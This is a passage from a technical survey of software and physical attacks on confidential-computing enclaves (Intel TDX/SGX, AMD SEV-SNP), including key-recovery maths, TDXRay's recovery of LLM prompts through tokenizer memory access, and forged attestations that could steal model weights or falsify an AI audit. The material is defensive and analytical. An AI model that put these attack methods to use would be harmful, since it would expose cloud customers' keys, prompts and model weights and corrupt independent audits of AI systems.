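| Plundervolt (2019) | Sixth- to tenth-generation Core, some small Xeons | RSA and AES keys | Microcode and BIOS updates that disable voltage control |
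| SGAxe (2020) | Core up to the ninth generation | Attestation keys | Microcode; new keys |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Tenth-generation Core, third-generation Xeon | AES and RSA keys, and the key that protects the attestation key in storage | Microcode |
| Downfall (2023) | Sixth- to eleventh-generation Core, Xeon up to the third generation | AES keys from other programs; SGX data was also at risk | Microcode |

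All of these chips are older than TDX, so the attacks are mostly irrelevant to an audit on a current server. The theft of attestation keys still matters because an SGX enclave also signs TDX's attestations, so a comparable flaw in a current Xeon would let an attacker forge both SGX and TDX attestations. Researchers have already taken such keys from current servers, though they had to attach equipment to the memory bus.

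### Lowering the voltage

Plundervolt abused a control that let system software adjust the processor's voltage, which owners use to save power or reduce heat. Setting the voltage slightly too low makes some calculations come out wrong, including those inside an enclave. The host can't choose the error, but for some cryptography almost any error is enough to recover the secret key.

RSA signatures are the classic case, because a single faulty one can reveal the private key. The public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds either prime can calculate the private key. To save time, most programs calculate a signature in two halves, one using p and the other using q, and then combine them. Suppose the low voltage corrupts only the p half. The faulty signature s′ is then still correct with respect to q. If m is the message value and e the public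 exponent, s′<sup>e</sup> − m is a multiple of q but not of p. The greatest common divisor of that number and N is therefore q, which a computer can find almost instantly.

Intel's updates disabled the voltage control, and attestation shows whether a machine has those updates. This was the easiest of the three methods for Intel to block, because an enclave doesn't need its host to control the voltage.

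### How researchers twice broke TDX's defence against stepping

Intel knew about SGX-Step when it designed TDX. The host can start a TDX enclave only through the TDX module, a program that Intel signs and the processor protects. Control returns to the module after every interruption, so the module can check for signs of single-stepping.

In version 1.5, the module detected a possible attack if the enclave had barely advanced and fewer than 4,096 ticks of the processor's clock had passed. It then ran a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before returning control to the host, to try to make the host lose count.

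*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes two attacks that beat this defence. In the first, the host slows the processor core from 2.8 gigahertz to 800 megahertz. The clock keeps ticking at the same rate, so a single instruction takes long enough to avoid setting off the defence. The second attack, StumbleStepping, sets off the defence on purpose. The module then runs its extra instructions one at a time, accessing the same record in memory each time. By watching the cache for those accesses, the host can count the instructions that the defence was meant to hide.

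They used both attacks to steal signing keys on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. The signatures were of a common type called ECDSA, which needs a new secret random number k every time. Part of each signature is

s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd) mod n

where d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, and r and n are public. Anyone who learns k can solve for d. Knowing the first few bits of k for several signatures is also enough, with more work.

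The wolfSSL library produced k by dividing a larger random number. Its division routine estimated an answer and corrected it in a loop, which rarely needed a second pass. The code ran 178 instructions with one pass and 230 or 239 with two. On the elliptic curve the researchers chose, a second pass meant that the first 15 bits of k were all ones. They watched 700,000 signatures in 56 minutes, found the 12 they needed, and calculated the key in under two seconds. A similar attack on OpenSSL took 94 minutes and 170,000 signatures.

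These results are less alarming for an audit than they sound. Neither curve is in common use, and four of the six libraries that Wilke and colleagues examined generate k in a way that avoids the leak. An audit enclave also creates a new signing key for the connection that delivers the weights' decryption key, and it uses that signing key only a few times. The attacks also made signing roughly 100 to 500 times slower, which someone might notice.

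In its response, *TDXDown* (2024), Intel rated the first weakness 2.5 out of 10 for severity and said that module version 1.5.06 fixes it. It put StumbleStepping outside the scope of the defence and blamed the libraries for the stolen keys. Intel's researchers had separately found another way past the old defence, according to the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*.

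The new version counted instructions instead of relying on the clock, but it was broken in less than a year. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues found in *TDXploit* (2025) that its random numbers depended on information shared by everything running on the same core. They worked out that information by running their own TDX enclave on the core, and could then predict how far the module would let the victim run. Their stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, better than without Intel's defence. They attacked ECDSA in OpenSSL again, and recovered a secret that generates one-time login codes after observing a single use. With a separate cache attack, they recovered an AES key from 8,986 encryptions by an old implementation known to leak.

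Intel has said that it plans a fix. The attack takes 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, so stepping through a billion instructions would take about 43 days. Generating a reply with a large language model takes far more instructions than that. Stepping is therefore a danger to short cryptographic routines but not a practical way to trace a model's whole computation.

### Reading prompts with TDXRay

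A host can recover users' prompts to a language model in a TDX enclave without stepping through the enclave's execution. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, did this with a tool they built called TDXRay. The underlying leaks affected all three Xeon generations they tested, including the current Xeon 6.

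TDXRay starts with the old page attack. TDX hides the enclave's page tables from the host but lets the host block pages temporarily, which cloud companies need to do when they move a virtual machine to another server. Google (2023) had listed this as a concern in its first security review of TDX. TDXRay blocks pages and records which one the enclave tries to access next.

It then finds out which part of the page the enclave used. When the host tries to read the enclave's memory, TDX returns a fixed pattern that contains no data, but the response time varies. On the Xeon 6, the read took about 350 clock ticks if the enclave hadn't recently used that memory, and at least 150 more if it had. A recent write caused a longer delay than a recent read. TDXRay uses a more reliable test for the same effect to record the enclave's memory use in 64-byte pieces.

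The record exposes prompts through the language model's tokenizer, a program that splits text into words and parts of words and looks up each one's number in a large table. The table is arranged in short chains of entries, and the tokenizer follows a chain until it finds a match. In one example from Hornetz and colleagues, "Hello" is in the same chain as "PAINT". When a prompt contains "Hello", the host sees the tokenizer touch the entry for "PAINT", move on to the entry for "Hello" and stop. The entries where it stops, read in order, spell out the prompt. The tokenizer runs on the main processor, so moving the model to a protected GPU doesn't help.

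The host first has to find the table in the enclave's memory. For Llama 3.2, the table's 128,256 entries were spread over 2,175 pages. Hornetz and colleagues spent roughly six hours locating the entries by sending the model about 4,000 prompts of their own and watching which pages it used. They estimate that a better method would need about 120 prompts. The entries stay in the same positions until the program restarts.

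After that, they needed to see each prompt only once. They tested 500 one-sentence questions and 500 invented customer profiles on small versions of two open models.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions less than 50% similar | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles that gave up the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
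| Profiles that gave up all the credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenize a question under attack | 62 ms | 346 ms |

For the questions, the researchers used another language model to pick the prompt out of the raw results. They didn't need one for the profiles because they only checked whether each detail appeared exactly.

The attack needs the model's vocabulary, so keeping that secret would block it in this form. Hornetz and colleagues did not try to recover the model's replies, although they expect that to work because turning numbers back into text also involves a table. They tested the attack on a single-core virtual machine with a program written for the experiment. They did not test a server handling many prompts at once, which might be harder to follow.

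The first of these limits disappears when the audit runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer wrote the vocabulary. The auditor's secret questions are then exposed to the party the enclave was meant to hide them from. To find the table, the developer would still have to run known prompts through the tokenizer during the same session. A warm-up routine in its inference code could do that, and few reviewers would think it odd.

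The weights are much safer from this kind of attack. A typical model reads its weights in the same order whatever their values are, so a list of the addresses it used reveals almost nothing about those values. The list could reveal the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, and researchers have reconstructed the designs of neural networks from cache activity. If a model sends different inputs to different specialised sub-networks, the host might also see which of them it used. A developer may want to keep those details secret, but they are not nearly enough to make a working copy of the model.

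### What Intel patches and what it leaves to programmers

Intel patches bugs that let a host read enclave memory outright. Google's second review of TDX, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), found the most serious recent one. The review examined the features that let a cloud company move a running enclave between servers. These features and others had added almost 35,000 lines of code to the TDX module.

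A malicious host could interrupt the module while it was importing an enclave and switch on the enclave's debug setting, which the module had already checked and didn't check again. A host can read everything in an enclave that has debugging on, so it could have read any weights in the enclave's memory. The attack worked after the enclave had passed attestation and received its secrets, and one server could act as both the sender and the receiver of the enclave.

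For a developer, this flaw was far worse than any of the side channels above but much easier to deal with. It affected only enclaves whose owners allowed migration, and the attestation report shows whether an enclave allows it. Intel fixed the flaw between September and December 2025, along with four others that leaked parts of the TDX module's own memory. Google found no sign that anyone had used these flaws against its customers. A model owner can refuse to release the key to any enclave that allows migration or runs an old version of the module.

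Intel treats leaks through memory use differently. In its April 2026 response to TDXRay, Intel said that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack by following the company's advice on side channels. It had given a similar answer on StumbleStepping. *T-time attack analysis* reports that Intel replied "no further actions required" about T-Time, a 2025 attack that times page accesses on TDX. The maintainers of the vulnerable libraries issued the fixes for T-Time.

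Intel's advice amounts to secret-independent programming, which AMD also recommends. Hornetz and colleagues applied this to the tokenizer by replacing its table with one whose lookups look the same from outside whichever entry the program reads. Each lookup took between 52 and 369 times as long, but that is still only microseconds per token, which is little compared with the time the model takes to answer. An auditor could reasonably insist on this change before sending secret questions to someone else's server.

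Doing the same for everything in an audit enclave would be much more work, partly because compilers sometimes reintroduce leaks that programmers have removed. Software in the enclave could instead monitor for attacks, since TDXRay causes unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. Hornetz and colleagues did not test this defense.

Intel could also help without waiting for chips with redesigned caches. Many enclaves, probably including an audit enclave, never need the host to move or rearrange their memory while they run. TDX has no setting that lets such an enclave forbid the host from blocking its pages. Hornetz and colleagues propose adding one, which would remove the signal that TDXRay uses to follow the tokenizer.

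## How has AMD SEV been broken from software?

Software-only attacks have done more damage to AMD's confidential virtual machines than to Intel's. A malicious host can watch an AMD enclave's memory use and step through its code much as it can on TDX. Since October 2025, researchers have also found at least three separate ways for a host to read and change everything in an AMD enclave and to forge its attestation.

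AMD numbers its processor designs Zen 1 to Zen 5. SEV-SNP requires Zen 3 or later, which for servers means third- to fifth-generation EPYC processors.

### Comparing ciphertext

Memory encryption on AMD servers is deterministic, and for years the host could also read the ciphertext. CipherLeaks, a 2021 attack, exploited both properties.

Whenever the host interrupts an enclave, the processor saves the enclave's registers (the values it is working on) to a fixed place in encrypted memory. The host can't decrypt them, but it can compare the ciphertext from one interruption to the next. OpenSSL's code for ECDSA signatures handled the secret number k one bit at a time, and each bit passed through a register, so the host saw one ciphertext for 0 and another for 1. The researchers read off k and used it to calculate the private key.

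OpenSSL's programmers had followed AMD's advice on secret-independent code, but this is no defence against someone who can see when an encrypted value changes.

AMD responded with a microcode update for Zen 3 that mixes a random value into the registers each time the processor saves them. The update left the rest of memory exposed, including the copies of registers that an operating system saves when it switches between programs.

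*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) made the comparison more powerful. SEV-SNP lets the host move an enclave's encrypted pages around in memory, and the hardware re-encrypts each page for its new address. A host can therefore move a page containing a secret to an address, record the ciphertext, and then move a page containing a guess to the same address. If the ciphertexts match, the guess was right. The host gets its guesses into the enclave by sending the enclave data to process.

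This attack threatens passwords and keys more than model weights. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so the host must already know or control most of a block to guess the rest. If it knows 15 of the bytes, it needs at most 256 guesses for the last one. A block of weights typically holds eight unknown two-byte numbers, and guessing them all at once is infeasible.

Ciphertext hiding, which AMD introduced with Zen 5, stops the host from reading the ciphertext. It is optional, but an enclave's owner can require it in the launch policy, a list of conditions which is included in the attestation report. The policy can also forbid the host from moving pages. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, programmers have to protect sensitive data themselves.

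A host can learn which data an enclave uses even without comparing ciphertexts. Giner, Neela and Gruss found that AMD chips don't keep the encrypted and decrypted versions of the same data in the cache together. When the enclave uses its version, the processor removes the host's. The host can load the encrypted version, wait, and check whether it is still there, which reveals whether the enclave touched that data. This is close to the signal that TDXRay uses on Intel chips to recover prompts. Other researchers got similar information from features that let a cloud company divide cache and memory bandwidth among its customers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* puts those techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

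### Changing what the enclave computes

AMD said that SEV-SNP would stop a host from tampering with an enclave's memory. CacheWarp (2023) bypassed this protection without writing to memory.

When a program changes a value, the new value is at first only in the processor's cache, while memory still holds the old one. An AMD host could interrupt the enclave and tell the processor to empty the cache without saving the changes. The enclave then continued with the old value. SEV-SNP's page table didn't prevent this because it controls who may write to a page, and discarding the cached changes doesn't write anything.

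Suppose a program sets a variable to 0, checks a password, and changes the variable to 1 if the password is wrong. If the host restores the old value of 0, the program accepts the wrong password. Using variations on this attack, researchers logged in to a server without a password and gained full administrator rights. They also recovered an RSA private key from a cryptographic library by making it produce a faulty result, as Plundervolt did on Intel chips. AMD fixed CacheWarp with microcode on Zen 3, and Zen 4 was not vulnerable.

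StackWarp, which CISPA published in January 2026, instead corrupts the stack pointer, a register that tracks a program's position in the stack, the area of memory where it keeps local variables and return addresses. To save time, the processor tracks changes to the pointer in a separate circuit, the stack engine. A host running code on the other half of a hyperthreaded core can put the engine and the register out of sync, which shifts the enclave's stack pointer. The program may then read the wrong variable or return to the wrong place in its code.

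According to SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*, StackWarp affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and lets the host run its own code inside the enclave. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode from July 2025 for its newest server chips, about six months before the attack became public. The launch policy can also forbid hyperthreading, which would prevent the attacker from using the core's other thread.

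AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* describes another such bug, in which an enclave could reuse address translations left over from another virtual machine and so use the wrong memory. Heckler, one of two attacks in SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The host sent the enclave interrupts that no device had caused, and the enclave's response changed a register at a moment the attacker chose. AMD has released fixes for the TLB bug, and updates have blocked Heckler.

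Most of these demonstrations attacked login programs, which an audit enclave shouldn't have. But an audit enclave does have at least one yes-or-no check that an attacker would want to corrupt, which is whether both sides have approved a piece of code. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of attack on audit software. On an unpatched chip, there is no obvious reason it would be harder than getting past a password check.

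### A signature check with a published key

Microcode is the small programs inside a processor that carry out its more complicated instructions. AMD processors are supposed to accept only microcode updates that AMD has signed. Google researchers found that the processors could also accept updates that AMD had not signed. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, became public in February 2025.

Each update comes with the public key needed to check its signature. The processor has no room to store AMD's full public key, so it stores a short fingerprint of it and checks that the key in the update matches. This is safe only if nobody can make a second key with the same fingerprint. AMD calculated the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, which doesn't prevent this if an attacker knows its secret key. That secret key was the same on every chip the researchers examined, and AMD had taken it from an example in a public US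 government standard. The researchers could therefore make their own key pair that the processor accepted as AMD's.

As a demonstration, the researchers changed the processor's random-number instruction so that it always returned 4. This would be serious during key release, when the enclave needs a new key pair for its connection to the owner and has few sources of randomness that the host can't influence. If the host can predict the key pair, it can read what the owner sends.

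The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which a malicious cloud company would already have. In December 2024, AMD began giving customers updates that replaced the faulty check, and it made the fix visible in attestation reports. Zen 5 chips turned out to be affected too and got their updates in 2025.

### The Reverse Map Table

SEV-SNP records who owns each memory page in a table. AMD calls it the Reverse Map Table because it maps physical pages to the addresses programs use, the reverse of an ordinary page table.

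Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory needs a table of about 4 gigabytes. That is far too large to keep on the chip, so the table sits in ordinary memory. Some of its entries protect the table itself by marking the pages that hold it as off limits to the host.

This creates a problem when the server starts, which Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call a "Catch-22". Until the table is filled in, it has no entries to protect it. AMD has the security processor, the same small processor that signs attestations, fill in the table, and the chip is supposed to block the main processor cores from the table's memory until this is done.

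If the host can interfere at this stage, it can read an enclave's memory without breaking any encryption. The security processor keeps records on each enclave, including its measurement and whether its owner allows debugging, in memory that the table protects. A host that can change these records can turn debugging on and then ask the security processor to decrypt the enclave's memory.

Schlüter and Shinde's RMPocalypse attack (2025) exploited a gap in the blocking that let the main cores change part of the table while the security processor was still filling it in. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a single write was enough. Once the host controlled one entry, it could change the others. According to the researchers' own page, *RMPocalypse* (2025), the attack works on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP.

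AMD's description was milder. The server maker MiTAC Computing repeats it on its security page, which describes a race condition that could result in "loss of SEV-SNP guest memory integrity". SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. A developer who read only this might think an attacker could damage data in an enclave but not read it, when the attack exposed all of it.

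AMD released a fix in October 2025, but the table had another weakness. AMD's modern server processors consist of several pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. When the security processor writes to an address, this network determines where the write goes. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the ETH Zurich researchers who found the problem, explains that the BIOS and the hypervisor configure the network. That was reasonable when both were trusted, but they can still change the routes under SEV-SNP, which is supposed to work without trusting either.

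Fabricked (2026) used this to keep the security processor's writes from reaching the table. Some addresses on a server lead to memory and others to devices. The researchers found that the network checked the rules for devices first, although AMD's documentation implied that the security processor's memory requests would follow the rules for memory. With a false device rule in place, the security processor reported that it had set up the table when it hadn't. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack has a 100% success rate and requires neither physical access nor running code in the victim's enclave. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the server fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025.

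The ETH Zurich group found two more attacks on the same network. BreakFAST redirects the security processor's writes to other components on the chip and uses them to take over the network's controls. Staleus makes the security processor ignore the main cores' caches, without changing the routes. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, the security processor may then copy an old version of a page, losing the enclave's latest changes.

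The researchers argue that the network has too many interacting settings to test them all, and they expect that fixing the problem will require a new design. They have an interest in saying so, but four attacks on one network within about a year support their argument.

### Mior

The fourth of these attacks was Mior, which the ETH Zurich team made public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes it in detail.

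The attack begins with a modified BIOS that leaves the memory-routing settings unlocked. While SEV-SNP is starting up, the host redirects the security processor's writes from main memory to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the security processor reads the values back to check them. The card returns exactly what was written, so the check succeeds and the server starts without errors. Part of the table in main memory is still blank, including the entry that protects the table itself, and the hypervisor can now fill in that part with any values.

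The team used this to enable debugging on a confidential virtual machine whose owner had disabled it, then read and wrote the machine's memory with the security processor's debug commands. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software, with a genuine AMD signature.

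Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. It doesn't help when the security processor itself decrypts the memory and hands it over.

In an audit, either attack would be enough to steal the weights. The host could let the real enclave pass attestation, wait for it to decrypt the weights, and then read them from memory. Or it could start an enclave containing its own software, forge the measurement the developer expects, and receive the decryption key. A developer who is also the host could use the same forgery against the auditor, by running a fake test program that collects the auditor's questions or reports whatever score the developer wants.

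To use Mior, an attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a suitable device, such as one of the many graphics cards in an AI server. A cloud company or an auditor with its own server meets all these requirements. An intruder who has broken into the hypervisor would still have to install a modified BIOS and restart the server, which makes Mior harder to carry out remotely than RMPocalypse. Even so, the attack is in scope, because AMD treats the BIOS as hostile in its threat model for SEV-SNP.

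The researchers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 chip called the EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but had no machine of either kind whose BIOS they could change. Mior is a different flaw from Fabricked, though *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, describes it as corrupting the routing "yet again". AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior.

### Skyfall

Skyfall, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, became public in the same week. An attacker needs only control of the hypervisor to use it, but it leaks small amounts of data, whereas Mior gives access to everything. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671.

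It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. A processor core keeps recently used data in a small cache, where each item can be in one of several slots. To save time, the core predicts the slot from a short hash of the item's address and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the core sometimes reads the wrong item. The core discards that item after the full check, but other instructions may already have started to use it, and their timing reveals something about its value.

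Earlier attacks relied on hashes of virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL*, the team's summary, shows that the core also hashes physical addresses and its own internal addresses. An attacker can choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of an address holding data they have no right to read.

The host still needs to get the enclave's data into the cache, which it does by making the enclave fail to start. To start or resume an enclave, the core loads the enclave's saved registers from memory, the same ones that CipherLeaks observed in encrypted form. If something is wrong, the core stops and returns control to the host. By then, part of the saved state is in the cache unencrypted, and after a failed start the core skips its usual clean-up.

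The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. To make the key easier to recover, they changed the machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could stop the machine at the right moment with SEV-Step, a technique for running an AMD enclave one step at a time. This is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate the whole attack on an unmodified machine. Skyfall can read the enclave's ordinary memory only in a very limited way. The team also used Skyfall outside enclaves to recover decrypted microcode updates and protected memory belonging to the server's firmware.

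Nobody could copy a large model through a leak this narrow. But the host usually has the encrypted weights file, and the key that decrypts it may be only 32 bytes long. If that key passes through the enclave's registers, as the disk-encryption key did, the host might be able to recover it with Skyfall and decrypt the weights.

### Which fixes have shipped

The table lists the main attacks. "Hypervisor" means that the attacker needs control of the hypervisor or equivalent administrator rights on the host.

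| Attack | Access needed | Result | Affected chips | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherLeaks (2021) | Hypervisor | Signing keys | SEV chips up to Zen 3 | 2021 for saved registers on Zen 3; ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 |
| CacheWarp (2023) | Hypervisor | Undone changes to memory, login without a password, an RSA key | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | November 2023, Zen 3 only |
| CVE-2024-56161 (2025) | Hypervisor | Altered microcode | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | From December 2024 |
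| RMPocalypse (2025) | Hypervisor | All enclave memory, forged attestation | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | October 2025 |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Attacker's code runs in the enclave | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | July 2025 for the newest server chips |
| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | All enclave memory, forged attestation | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | All enclave memory, forged attestation | Zen 5; perhaps Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware dated August 2026; full package due December 2026 |
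| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Register values, a disk-encryption key | EPYC; the older flaw it builds on affects Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Microcode dated August 2026; full package due November 2026 |

Only the last two rows matter for an audit today. AMD lists new security processor firmware to counter Mior and new microcode to counter Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, according to The Hacker News. As of 5 December, there seems to be no public confirmation that either package has shipped.

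After AMD ships a package, each server maker has to build it into a BIOS update for its own machines, and whoever runs the server has to install that update before the server is protected. In an audit, the server's operator may be the party the developer is worried about.

The developer can check the firmware version for itself, though. AMD published the lowest version that fixes Fabricked, so the developer can refuse to release the key to anything older. Mior shouldn't let a host fake its firmware version, because the security processor adds the version to the attestation report itself and signs the report with a key that depends on that version. The exception is EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 server chip, from which researchers have stolen the root secret behind those keys.

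A version check only covers flaws that AMD has already fixed, and new ones keep turning up. In February, AMD (2026) listed several flaws found in its own and outside audits. One, rated 8.7 for severity, let a privileged attacker turn on a debug interface. In the spring of 2026, even if a developer had required every SEV-SNP fix that AMD had published, including the one for Fabricked, a Zen 5 server that passed the check would still have been vulnerable to Mior.

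## What can an attacker do with physical access to the server?

An attacker who can open a server and attach a device to its memory can steal an enclave's keys, read its contents or fake its measurement. Firmware updates have blocked most known software attacks on enclaves, but they cannot change how current chips encrypt memory. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers carried out physical attacks with equipment costing between about $10 and $1,000. As Chuang and colleagues note, companies that rely on enclaves have often argued that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

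A server's memory sits on removable modules that plug into slots. The wires connecting these modules to the processor, called the memory bus, carry data and its addresses. An attacker with physical access can record or alter this traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot.

### Watching addresses with a $170,000 analyser

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it over the memory bus, but it doesn't encrypt the addresses, because ordinary memory modules can't decrypt them. Lee, Jung and colleagues exploited this in an attack they called Membuster, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). They put an interposer on the memory bus of a machine with an Intel SGX processor and recorded the addresses sent while an enclave ran.

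They attacked two programs: the spell-checker Hunspell and Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory. Hunspell looks up each word of a document in a large table. The addresses it reads depend on the word, so a list of them reveals the text, much as TDXRay recovers a prompt from the tokenizer's lookups. They needed only one uninterrupted run to recover most of the sensitive data.

Only memory accesses that miss the processor's caches show up on the bus, so Lee and colleagues used their control of the host to shrink the cache space available to the addresses that interested them. They didn't have to interrupt the enclave or block its pages, so software watching for those signs would find nothing. A TDX setting that stopped the host from blocking pages would hinder TDXRay but would not help against an interposer. Secret-independent programming would help against an interposer.

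Recording was the expensive part. On a common type of memory, the addresses alone came to 4.47 gibibytes per second, so a $170,000 analyser with 64 gibibytes of storage filled up in about 14 seconds. Two companies rented out models with less storage for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so even then an attacker could have paid much less, but Chuang and colleagues quote $170,000 as the accepted cost of such an attack.

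### Two addresses for the same memory

Each memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size and other details, which the server reads when it starts. In BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, the attacker edits this data so that the module appears larger than it is. The processor then uses addresses for memory that doesn't exist, and the module maps them onto memory that already has an address.

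AMD's page table records ownership by address, so the host can't write to an enclave's page at the page's usual address. But the table doesn't protect a second address that leads to the same page. Although the host sees only ciphertext there, it can save that ciphertext and restore it later. The processor accepts the old version because SEV-SNP's encryption doesn't guarantee freshness.

In their conference slides, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) put the total cost of the BadRAM attack at about $10. The attacker needs access to the memory module only once. The team used the attack to break SEV-SNP's attestation.

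Intel's server chips already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up, and AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a similar check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 for severity and lists new firmware for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. AMD also recommends memory modules with locked descriptions. If the description is unlocked, someone with administrator rights on the host may be able to edit it without touching the machine, so BadRAM was partly a software attack.

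A check at start-up can't detect duplicate addresses created later. Battering RAM, which some of the same researchers published in September 2025, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, then creates them. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, the device cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

On Intel servers, the attack exposed data inside SGX enclaves. Because SGX enclaves share a memory key, the attackers could feed a victim's ciphertext to their own enclave and have the processor decrypt it. On AMD servers, the device got around the new check against BadRAM. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that the method could compromise an enclave's confidentiality and integrity.

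Battering RAM works only on DDR4 server memory. Its successor, DDR5, sends commands in a different format that blocks this kind of address-swapping (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). Intel's processors with TDX use DDR5, so an audit on one would not be exposed to Battering RAM.

### How TEE.fail steals a certification key

On the older SGX chip in the Membuster experiment, recording the encrypted data as well as the addresses would have revealed little more. Current server chips use deterministic encryption, so an attacker who knows when to look can learn a secret from a short recording made with cheap, outdated equipment.

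The WireTap attack, which became public in September 2025, showed that an attacker with physical access to an Intel SGX server with DDR4 memory can obtain a key for forging SGX attestations. The researchers recorded encrypted data on the bus and built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to known values. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes.

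A month later, members of the same group published TEE.fail, which does the same on DDR5 and also affects TDX and AMD's newest chips. On Intel servers, they targeted the provisioning certification key, a device-specific key that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on.

The attackers first have to get the data they want onto the memory channel they are monitoring. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which gives DDR5 servers 16 separate channels to memory, and the equipment could monitor only one. Chuang and colleagues changed the host's operating system to place the memory they wanted to see on that channel. They also emptied the caches to force the data onto the bus, and controlled the enclave's page accesses so they knew which part of the signing program was running.

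The signing program uses ECDSA, as did the programs attacked in TDXdown. For each signature, it multiplies a fixed, publicly known point P on an elliptic curve by the secret number k. To save time, the program processes k in groups of bits rather than one bit at a time. It first calculates a table with one multiple of P for each possible value of a group. With groups of four bits, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and the program would use entry 11 for the group 1011.

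Anyone can calculate the entries in this table, because P is public. The secret is which entries the program picks and in what order. Since encrypting an entry always gives the same ciphertext, the attackers can compile a dictionary of the encrypted entries. As the program works through k, it fetches one entry for each group of bits, and the entry's ciphertext appears on the bus. Matching each ciphertext to the dictionary reveals that group of bits, so the attackers have all of k when the program finishes.

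As in TDXdown, an attacker who knows k can calculate the private key. TEE.fail needed only one signing operation to do this, while TDXdown needed hundreds of thousands of signatures.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers say hobbyists could assemble it from second-hand goods. The server had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's verification system rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. An attacker can use the stolen key to sign false attestations on any machine, including one with no enclave.

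An attacker can also take private keys directly from an enclave, without going through attestation. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its data private with SGX, and used the stolen key to obtain the master key for the whole network. An audit enclave also uses private keys, including the one that protects the connection over which the developer sends the weights' decryption key. The researchers didn't attack that kind of connection, but protecting Intel's signing enclaves alone would not make it safe.

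Researchers tested an AMD Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding, which doesn't keep the ciphertext off the memory bus. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's secret-independent ECDSA code inside a confidential virtual machine, much as CipherLeaks had done from software in 2021.

Like Heracles, TEE.fail reveals only data that can be matched against a list of likely values, so an attacker can't use it to read model weights. Someone trying to steal a model would mainly use it to get keys.

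### How DDRop makes old data look current

TEE.fail used bulky second-hand equipment that couldn't keep up with DDR5, so the researchers had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems with a small interposer that interferes with memory traffic at full speed. The parts cost $159 per device when ordered for ten devices, not counting labour or research. The team has published the designs and software, so a later attacker would not have to repeat most of the research.

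DDRop exploits the way memory handles transmission errors. It makes a write look faulty, so the memory module discards it, and blocks the module's error report from reaching the processor. The old data stays in place. When the processor next reads that address, the data decrypts normally and the processor treats it as current. SGX's original counter tree would have detected this, but neither Intel nor AMD has an equivalent on current servers.

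On TDX, discarding a write was enough to give the researchers access to all of the server's memory. Each TDX enclave has page tables that determine which physical memory it can access. These tables are in encrypted memory, and only the TDX module is supposed to change them. When the module creates a new table, it first fills the table with empty entries.

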